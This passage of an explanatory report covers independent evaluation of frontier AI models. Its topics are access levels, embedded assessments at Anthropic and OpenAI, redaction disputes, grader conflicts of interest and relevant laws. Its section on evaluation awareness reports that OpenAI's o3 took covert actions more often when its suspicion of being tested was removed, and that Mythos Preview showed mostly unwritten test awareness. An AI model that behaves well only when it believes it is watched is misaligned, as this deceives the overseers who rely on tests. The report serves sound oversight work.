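METR therefore looked at the wider argument. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as its assessment, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its May review of an earlier report, METR had also accepted Anthropic's conclusion about risk but faulted the argument for it. This time they disagreed about a threshold, so a small difference in judgement could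 change what the company has to do. McCandlish said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stands.

Anthropic has other measurements that are harder to compare with METR's. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The ratings may be accurate, but the figure could also rise because a newer model gives Claude more credit for the same work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. That doesn't contradict the 26 percent, since a model can lead some tasks while people direct the project, but it makes the definition of "leads" important. Outsiders could test the figure by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing Claude's ratings.

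Anthropic is sometimes cautious about its own figures. *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Outsiders have been more sceptical about Anthropic's survey results. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what a reported fourfold gain would mean. On one reading, AI assistance would have to help Anthropic as much as if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. Redwood thinks a gain of that kind is very unlikely. The dispute is partly about the definition, so giving the same survey to different people wouldn't settle it.

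### Which gaps a different scorer would have closed

Changing the scorer would have done little to narrow the largest gaps. ARC Prize produced both of Astra's scores, and METR produced all three of Sol's. OpenAI and Epoch could have made their o3 results comparable by testing the same version of the model on the same problems with the same settings. People had to recheck the answers to fix the faulty keys, and a developer did that for SWE-bench Verified. A central body could require companies to use common settings and publish them, but companies could follow such rules and still do their own scoring.

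An independent scorer would have made the most difference to Anthropic's claim about a factor of 2. Anthropic's estimate was just below 2 and very uncertain, so the company could say either "not yet" or "roughly". METR had no stake in that choice and preferred the wording that gave more warning. Its separate verdict was useful even though its estimate was almost the same as Anthropic's.

These cases can't show that developers score fairly when the result could delay a launch. Automatic checks decided most of the benchmark scores, which left little room for generous scoring. The companies also knew that outsiders could test their public models. No outsider rescored the developer's transcripts in any of these examples.

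## What outside graders may see and publish

An outsider can rescore a developer's transcripts only if the developer hands them over. The developer also controls access to most of the other evidence behind a score, including unreleased models, training data and the staff who ran the test. It usually has some say over what outsiders tell the public. Evaluators negotiated with Anthropic and OpenAI over access and disclosure in the autumn of 2026, when both companies agreed to let outsiders work inside them.

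### How much access a judgement needs

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't define the term. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to make it more precise in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Each level covers how evaluators can examine the model, what the developer tells them and how long they have. These levels are separate from the assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues, which are for audits of a whole company.

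With black-box access, evaluators can send prompts and read the replies, but can't look inside the model. Grey-box access gives them a partial view, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. It also lets them fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. With white-box access, they can see and change the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer.

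| Level | Model access | Information | Time | A judgement it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including earlier checkpoints, a version that rarely refuses, the written reasoning and the option to switch off safety filters | Risky topics in the training data; the standing instructions the model receives; the company's brief statements about its own tests; how the safeguards work | At least 20 working days | Whether a model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it refused |
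| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and the safety filters' responses | Adds the released system's tools and settings, and a detailed description of the company's test methods | At least 20 working days | Whether some extra training brings out a dangerous skill |
| AL3 | Adds full white-box access and direct access to the safety filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, and the company's full test reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days | Whether the company's reported scores match its transcripts |

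Word probabilities help evaluators measure rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who collects 1,000 replies has about a 37 percent chance of never seeing it (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). At AL2, the evaluator can calculate the probability of that exact answer without waiting for it to appear. If the answer could take many different forms, the evaluator would still need to collect a large sample.

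Outside graders need the transcripts to rescore a company's own tests. Charnock and colleagues put transcripts at AL3, alongside the most experimental kinds of model access, but a grader can read them without seeing any activations. They also say that companies may mix levels, so a developer nervous about white-box access could still give graders its test transcripts.

Evaluators have often had too little time even for AL1. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release had a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun ones that failed. A rushed test can miss a dangerous ability, or exaggerate one if nobody has time to recheck a surprising success. Giving evaluators more information doesn't help much if they have no time to read it. But during a longer test, the developer may change the model so much that the results no longer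 apply to the version it releases.

Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might be enough for a small update, and that AL3 might suit a model whose release depends on the results. But in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box methods on a proprietary model. They thought the leading companies could clearly provide AL2. It carries some security risk, since someone could use word probabilities to work out a model's size, but evaluators can do most AL2 work through an interface that leaves the model on the developer's servers.

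### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written in May with the auditing group AVERI, argues that this "evaluation awareness" makes black-box tests for deception less informative.

Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 partway through a test to try to measure how the model's suspicion of being tested affects its behavior. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 suspected a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such passages into other runs, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. A grader could therefore score every unedited transcript in the first set correctly and still report only about half the rate at which the model misbehaves when it isn't thinking about tests. The experiment required editing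 the model's reasoning, which an outsider with ordinary black-box access couldn't have done.

Reading a model's reasoning shows that it suspects a test only if the model writes the suspicion down. Anthropic looked for signs of evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview's activations, the numbers the model computes internally. It found unwritten awareness in 6.5 percent of cases and written awareness in 0.8 percent, so someone who read only the text would have missed most of it. Reading activations can be wrong too, because it relies on interpreting those numbers.

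Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to the model's raw reasoning and activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a company has a tool that suppresses the model's suspicion during the company's own tests, Apollo wants outsiders to get an equivalent. More generally, it proposes giving outside evaluators the same kinds of access that the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it.

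Apollo, which sells evaluations, goes beyond its evidence when it tells evaluators to assume that a model's awareness of being tested always makes an important difference to black-box results. A model that solves a hard maths problem has shown that it can, whether or not it suspected a test. But the parity rule is reasonable and would make scores from developers and outsiders easier to compare. If the developer suppresses the model's suspicion and outsiders can't, they are in effect testing different behaviour.

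Evaluators could also look at what a model does in real work, where there is no test to recognise. Developers already use their best models to write code and run experiments, and they keep the records of that work internally.

### Working inside the company

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues set out how outsiders could use such records. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. The main purpose is to judge risks from the company's internal use of AI. These risks depend on what its AI agents are allowed to do and who monitors them, and a developer can't easily reproduce those conditions for remote evaluators. Even if it built a copy, the evaluators would struggle to tell whether the copy matched the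 real system, which changes constantly.

Working on site can also protect secrets better. A remote evaluator needs credentials that could be stolen, while an evaluator on site can use a company laptop in a locked room. Other fields already do this. In American patent cases, experts may have to read source code on the owner's secured computers and leave without a copy. Inspectors from the European Central Bank get a lockable office and read-only access to a bank's systems.

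A developer and its evaluators have to agree on what the evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms protect each side, what they publish, and whom they tell about a serious problem. Depending on these choices, evaluators might visit only when the developer wants them to or arrive without warning, and the public might get a detailed report or never learn that the visit took place.

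Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the alignment of the models. Evaluators should be able to see whatever an employee doing similar work can see, and the company should give a reason whenever it refuses a request. Evaluators should work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive details, but the evaluators would control the text and say whether any cuts affect the conclusions. If the company leaves serious problems unresolved, evaluators should take them to its board or another oversight body, and to a government body if all else fails.

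These recommendations rest more on practice in other industries than on experience with AI. In the first embedded assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks examining part of Anthropic's monitoring. The outsiders who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident could not query the model involved. Both exercises were useful to the companies, but they provide little evidence of how evaluators would behave after a year inside a company or how the company would treat them after several unfavorable reports.

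Charnock and colleagues also mention an exit clause that lets a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish, as a way to manage its reputational risk. Such a clause would come close to a veto. Readers would then see only the reports that companies were willing to accept, which would defeat much of the purpose of outside grading.

Companies have a reasonable worry that a court could demand an outside evaluator's notes. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments are voluntary, a developer that invites outsiders in takes on a legal risk that a less careful rival avoids. A law requiring assessments of every large developer would remove that disadvantage, but not the risk itself.

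### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* carries Reuters' account of the terms, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds details about architecture and contact with staff. OpenAI signed with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's terms are the best documented of the four because Mowshowitz (2026) quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and UA.News summarizes them in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

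| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR employees with company hardware and office space | Six Apollo researchers for four months, plus the other three groups |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | A set task for each group; Apollo examines agreed claims about particular models and periods |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can use | Some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the task |
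| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share architecture when the stakes justify it | From Apollo, material that is infeasible or unsafe to share or that is valuable intellectual property, but not data that is merely unfavourable |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks | Apollo talks to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and can suggest others |
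| Publication | METR needs no approval, and Anthropic has no veto over its findings | Apollo will publish two reports, but can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can object in public without revealing the missing text | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions |

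Anthropic gives METR general access and lists the exceptions, so METR can follow up on something nobody expected. OpenAI instead provides what it thinks a particular task needs. Apollo's work there concerns four claims, so Apollo may never see a problem that lies outside them. The claims are that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers' intentions, that strong tests don't draw out such behaviour, that the model hasn't attempted it during internal use, and that its reasoning would reveal an attempt.

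A grader with a narrow task can still get deep access. OpenAI will let Apollo see the rewards and available reasoning from training runs and send prompts to intermediate versions of the models. A grader needs this kind of evidence to decide whether a good result is genuine. According to Mowshowitz, METR will choose its own priorities within the one training run it examines for OpenAI. ITPro reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which is close to the independent checking that many developers say they want.

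Anthropic's generous terms don't apply to all its evaluators. The company plans three tiers, and METR is alone in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can publish without approval, and those in the lowest do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. There are good reasons to keep details of such weapons secret, but Anthropic could redact them, as it does with METR's work, without having power over the whole review. NDTV reports that Anthropic sees these partnerships as early-stage and will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

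### What employees can tell an evaluator

Employees may know things that the log of a run doesn't record, such as why the team discarded it. Charnock and colleagues expect employees to say more in informal conversation than in formal interviews, perhaps including concerns they haven't raised with their managers. They list this as a risk to the company's secrets, but it's also one of the best reasons to have evaluators work on site.

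If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's researchers, Apollo's agreement with OpenAI requires the researchers to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, Boise State Public Radio reports.

The attestation rule limits what Apollo can do with an approved conversation. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team ran a test five times and kept only the best result. Apollo could publish this only if it found the other four runs in the records or if OpenAI formally confirmed it. The rule protects OpenAI against an employee who misremembers. But when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns what somebody has said, and with a short list of approved contacts it may be able to guess who. Employees who know about a bad score may therefore keep quiet. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

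The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed a different arrangement, in which developers would allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access.

Much of the criticism of the November terms compares them with the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who had complained about the lack of Slack access, told Boise State Public Radio that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. It would be unusual for an employee to be allowed to discuss company business only with approved colleagues.

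After OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, they made a similar complaint, saying they worried that the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had an employee's access and weren't there to do one specific job. In his view, Altman's promise was an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly. Korbak's opinion carries some weight because he had seen such an investigation from the inside, but he may also have a grievance about being fired. Boise State Public Radio gives no reason for the dismissals, so its account is not evidence that OpenAI fired anyone for supporting outside evaluators.

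OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that assessors have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said they have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging key safety claims.

Both sides have a point, because they judge the terms by different standards. Access to the right models, data and engineers may be enough to test four specific claims, but it isn't the access an employee has. Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion, though he was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen four credible groups. He noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. Apollo Research, which had called for employee-level access in September, described its pilot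 as an ambitious first step towards broader access.

### The dispute over publication

Reuters reported in the week of the METR announcement that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared findings could reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. Another said the companies and evaluators often disagreed because the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and important evidence about a model's risks.

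Earlier arrangements gave the companies more control. In June, OpenAI could block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to say what kind of material it had removed. They said they expected more transparency in future. Apollo's November terms are better because Apollo can explain how each cut affects its conclusions.

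A company can also control much of the evidence in a report without having a veto over its conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote its own conclusions about several developers, but each developer approved which of its non-public facts could appear. Readers of such a report may therefore not see the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

Letting a company hide its redactions probably does more harm than letting it make them. Readers who know that a company has removed the main evidence can treat the conclusion with caution, but those who don't know will assume the report is complete. Evaluators who have read the original can help readers judge the redactions. In its March review of Anthropic's risk report, METR (2026) discussed the scope of the company's redactions and whether it agreed with the public reasons for them. Under the October agreement, it can do the same when Anthropic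 redacts METR's own work. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can explain the nature of a cut and say whether it was justified, without revealing the text.

### Trade secrets and the reader's need to check

Companies have good reason to worry about leaks. Details of how a company trains its models and how much computing power it uses would help a rival, and the evaluator METR works with several developers. Even an evaluator who steals nothing may find it hard to forget a clever solution seen at one company when working with the next. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need to keep their test questions from the developer.

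These worries are a better reason to restrict who sees the information than to keep independent graders out. The METR team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. But if METR's other researchers can't see the evidence, they can't catch their colleagues' mistakes. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an embedded evaluator can join a competitor, like the one-year restriction on some American bank examiners. They note that with strong enough rules, an evaluator could be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be able to join a rival immediately.

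The details the public needs depend on the kind of score. For a hacking test, readers mainly need the scoring rule, the number of runs, the number of successes and an account of the doubtful cases. In the earlier example, outside graders counted 24 successes in 100 attempts, the developer counted 18 and the safety limit was 20. An evaluator could publish those numbers and the reason for the six disagreements without disclosing anything about how the company trained the model, so trade secrecy would be a weak reason for the company to remove this information.

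The conflict is much harder to avoid when the evidence itself is secret, as with the training methods behind METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Apollo Research suggests that an independent third party can then examine the sensitive material and publish only the conclusion. This is far better than relying on the developer's word. But readers still can't check the reasoning, so they need to know that the evaluator is competent and has no reason to please the company.

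OpenAI's promise not to redact findings just because they are unfavourable is also hard to enforce, because a passage can be both embarrassing and confidential. Evaluators could reveal a biased pattern by publishing how many favourable and unfavourable passages the original report contained, and how many of each the company removed. Readers might learn, for example, that the company cut 6 of 40 favourable passages (15 percent) and 12 of 20 unfavourable ones (60 percent). There might be an innocent explanation, since a description of a security weakness is both unfavourable and dangerous to publish. But the company would still have to explain the difference, and the evaluator, who has read every passage, could say whether the explanation was true.

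## Who chooses and pays independent graders

An outside grader who has read every transcript may still go easy on a developer that decides who gets the next assessment. Developers make most of those decisions. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the private groups that had tested its o3 model. In November 2026 it picked four groups, again including METR and Apollo. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the outside team. The company has tried to shape the questions too. In September it published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

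### What a bad score costs the grader

Suppose a developer hires a grader for one model and may hire it again for the next. The grader finds a doubtful case that could go either way. If it passes the model, its chance of getting the next job is p, and if it fails the model, the chance is q. Let V be the value of the future work. Failing the model then costs the grader (p − q) × V on average. But if it passes a model that deserved to fail, there is a probability d that somebody finds out, and the damage to its reputation costs it L. Leniency pays when

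(p − q) × V > d × L.

If failing a model cuts a grader's chance of another job from 90 to 50 percent, and that future work is worth $2 million, failing the model costs the grader an expected $0.8 million. Passing it has an expected cost of only $0.3 million if there is a 5 percent chance that the undeserved pass is exposed, and exposure would cost the grader $6 million.

Many graders would resist this pressure, but developers' choices about which graders to keep can make scoring more lenient even if no grader ever changes a score. Suppose developers start with five naturally lenient graders and five strict ones. If they keep 90 percent of the lenient graders and half of the strict ones after each round, about 85 percent of those left after three rounds will be lenient.

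Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in an interview with CNBC (2026) whether an auditor would lose its business after an unfavourable report. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, the non-profit that promotes licensed evaluators, fears that graders who depend on large labs for revenue will start "rubber-stamping".

Two remedies follow from the formula. If someone other than the developer assigns the graders, p and q become equal, so a grader loses nothing by giving a bad score. Having someone regularly repeat the graders' work raises d.

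### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tried both remedies at once in a field experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Under that system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 percent. Many readings fell just below the limit, much as New York's exam scores clustered at the pass mark.

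The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the rules:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant couldn't shop for one.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Technicians returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

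Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met a pollution limit. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical spread between plants), and the worst polluters cut the most.

This is strong evidence that outside graders report differently when the rules for choosing, paying and checking them change, but it can't show how much each rule contributed. Random assignment and a flat fee would probably not be enough alone, since an auditor paid the same whatever happens could report a plausible number without visiting the plant.

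Repeat checks would be harder for AI than for chimney emissions, which a second technician can measure again, because two honest graders may disagree about whether a model meant to deceive its user. The checks would work best for scores with a clear rule, such as whether an agent broke into the right server by the permitted route. Gujarat's plants also had reason to fear a regulator, and honest grading may change a developer's behaviour much less if nobody can act on the score.

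### Graders who take no fee

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access to their models and free tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. For METR, V in the formula therefore includes access but not fees. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free computing give it a reason to keep up "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

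Adan and colleagues count an evaluator that runs on a developer's credits as only partly in control of its resources, because the developer can withdraw the credits. They count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasts. METR could therefore become more independent fairly easily by buying its tokens with donors' money, but it would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

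Graders can also have personal ties to developers. NPR reports that METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR responds that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

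METR's record is some evidence against the critics. In May 2026 it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported a claim about risk, and in October Anthropic gave it much more access than before. But Anthropic was then under heavy public pressure to give outsiders access, so a bad review might hurt an evaluator more when there is less pressure.

Taxpayers fund government institutes, so the institutes have no fees to lose. But OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes its agreements with both institutes as voluntary, which means a company could respond to harsh findings by sharing less. An institute also answers to a government that may want its AI industry to grow.

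### Accenture and the open letter

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. It also admits that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. For now Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool.

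Accenture is also Anthropic's business partner. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with the firm and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. If Faculty's evaluators reported that a Claude model was unsafe, they could hurt a product that their colleagues help sell. The value at risk, V, is then much larger than the evaluation fee. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict.

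L is arguably large too for a firm as big as Accenture, which doesn't need any single contract and has a reputation to protect, but the history of accounting makes that less reassuring. After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want the same rule for AI evaluators, which would bar them from selling advice on fixing the faults they find.

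On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on what independence requires. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* gives its three minimum conditions for an embedded evaluator:

- Frontier AI companies do not own or govern it.
- It has no other significant commercial business with them.
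- It accepts no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition. The letter's third condition is weaker than it looks, because it allows a developer to choose a grader, pay it a flat fee and decide afterwards whether to hire it again. The marketing blog Stan Ventures reports that OpenAI gives outside assessors either money or subsidised computing, and that OpenAI says this never depends on the results. That arrangement would meet the third condition, but a grader's income over several years can still depend on its findings if the developer drops graders whose findings it dislikes.

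The conditions also don't cover a company that might buy the grader. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, one of its four November assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a possible sale at that price could influence a grader far more than any fee. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like contracting. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, though, includes disclosure of conflicts and cool-off periods among its protocols.

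### Paying from a common fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system close to the one in Gujarat. The law would require AI companies to pay fees into a fund in advance, on a sliding scale. One body would decide which graders are qualified. A separately governed administrator would assign the work and pay for it, and neither the companies nor the graders would help govern that administrator.

For each assessment, qualified graders would submit a plan that states the question, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee would reject technically inadequate plans before comparing costs. If several graders qualified, they would take turns or compete. A company could object to a grader with a documented conflict or a gap in its qualifications, but couldn't choose the replacement. The administrator would pay when the grader reached agreed stages of the work, and wouldn't need to see the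 findings. Graders would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Part of the fund would pay for repeating assessments, and neither the companies nor the original graders could block the repeats.

The separation seems sound, but some of the precedents are weaker than they look. US law requires public companies to fund the board that oversees their auditors, yet the companies still hire and pay the auditors themselves. Drug companies' fees help fund the US regulator that reviews their trials, which is a closer precedent, although that regulator is a government agency. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on its platforms. The trust protects individual board members because trustees must agree before anyone's contract ends, but the board still relies on Meta to add money, just as a voluntary AI fund would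 rely on its contributors.

Under a simpler arrangement in British finance, the regulator can order an expert review of a firm and choose the expert, and the firm has to pay. A government could copy this for AI without first building a new system, and use it only when a model came close to a danger threshold.

A common fund also works only if there are enough graders to choose from. If only four groups are qualified and three have recently worked for the developer, random assignment does little to secure an independent grader.

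### What the rules require

As of late 2026, the main rules and proposals differ in who must be assessed and what the assessor does. The table relies on Kalkar and colleagues for its account of the American bills and laws.

| Rule | Status | Who needs an outside grader | Who picks the grader | What the grader does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025; signing is voluntary | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, with exceptions | The developer | Evaluates the model, which includes scoring |
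| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026; audits begin in 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year | No approving body named | Audits the company on catastrophic risk |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026; designations due by 2028 | Nobody | The state approves graders | Evaluates AI, if a company asks |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026; registration by 2029 | Nobody | The state only keeps a register | Nothing new |
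| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | The Commerce Department licenses graders | Verifies that catastrophic risks are under control |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | The companies that signed | The developer | Assesses safety practices |

The EU Code deals most directly with scoring. Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models alongside their own tests, with two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outsiders if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It also doesn't need them if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception could become important while graders are scarce. The EU's AI Act itself also allows the European Commission to evaluate a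 model and appoint independent experts to do it, so a public body in Europe can choose the grader.

Illinois requires auditors to be competent and "financially independent" of frontier companies. The effect of this requirement largely depends on whether an ordinary audit fee counts as financial dependence. An audit also needn't involve scoring. An auditor could confirm that a company ran the tests it had promised and recorded the results, without reading any transcripts to check whether the results were right.

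California's two laws define who may call themselves a qualified evaluator, but no developer has to use one. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the laws. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five approved evaluators, and passing an evaluation can give a company some help in civil lawsuits. That gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also another reason to look for a lenient grader.

The FRONTIER AI Act would go furthest towards a national standard, since it would also direct CAISI to develop evaluation frameworks. But licensing graders would not determine which of them evaluates each developer. Before 2008, banks shopped among credit rating agencies that also had government approval. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would also protect evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would let strict graders work without fear of being sued by developers, but it would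 reduce the legal risk for careless graders as well.

Under the White House accord, companies promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. CNBC describes the accord as the closest thing the industry has to a set of standards, but it came with no settled rules on funding, access or reporting. Lawsuits may add another check. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in the week the company announced its four assessors, alleging that 80 incidents showed a loss of control. A court may be able to demand evidence that no assessor gets to see, but only about harm that has already happened.

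None of these American laws yet makes a developer have its model scored by somebody it didn't choose.

### How many graders there are

Freedman estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR, one of the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Vals AI, which builds benchmarks for particular industries, grew from 8 employees to about 30 in 2026.

Funding is growing quickly. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, has offered evaluation researchers grants of $200,000 to $5 million for six months to two years. Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years comes to $200 million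 a year, nearly 15 times what METR received in contributions in 2024.

The workload is also growing. Leading labs release a model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, which makes about 30 releases a year for five developers. If a team of four needs 20 working days for each release, the work would take 2,400 person-days a year, or about 11 full-time people. Covering five kinds of risk would take about 55 people, and having a second team repeat everything would bring the total to about 110.

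A hundred people is more than twice METR's staff, but the AI industry could afford them. If each cost $500,000 a year, including computing, the total would be $50 million. Timing is the harder problem. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A group that can handle the average workload will fall behind when three companies release models in the same two weeks.

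When SecureBio tested OpenAI's Astra, for example, the two sides agreed on five business days, although a standard that several evaluators have adopted says that at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its test and ended up with four days.

Experts with no connection to the companies are also hard to find. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that excludes anyone who holds shares in the evaluated company, or whose immediate family does. That rule removes the clearest conflicts, but every such rule shrinks an already small pool of experts. Training new graders from auditing, security and medicine would help more than moving the same people between employers.

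METR's list of its work shows how capacity limits its choices. In 2025, METR published nine reports on particular models or pairs of models. In the first nine months of 2026, it published only two, along with five larger pieces of work on companies' risks, monitoring and incidents. The larger projects may well be more valuable, but they leave fewer people to score each new release.

### What a central body could score first

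With so few graders, it makes sense to begin with scoring that needs neither a developer's permission nor many people, such as scoring companies' public promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria. The scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. They published the supporting quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company can point to the exact judgement it disputes. The method doesn't measure whether companies keep their promises.

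Automatic benchmarks on public models could come next. Three of METR's nine model reports in 2025 involved no company and covered DeepSeek and Qwen models that anyone can download. For models that companies sell, a central body could pay the ordinary price, so it wouldn't depend on favours from developers. ARC Prize's tests of Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each. Running ten benchmarks at $30,000 apiece on all 30 releases each year would cost about $9 million. The scores would come after release, but they would be comparable and would show whether a developer's earlier claims were accurate.

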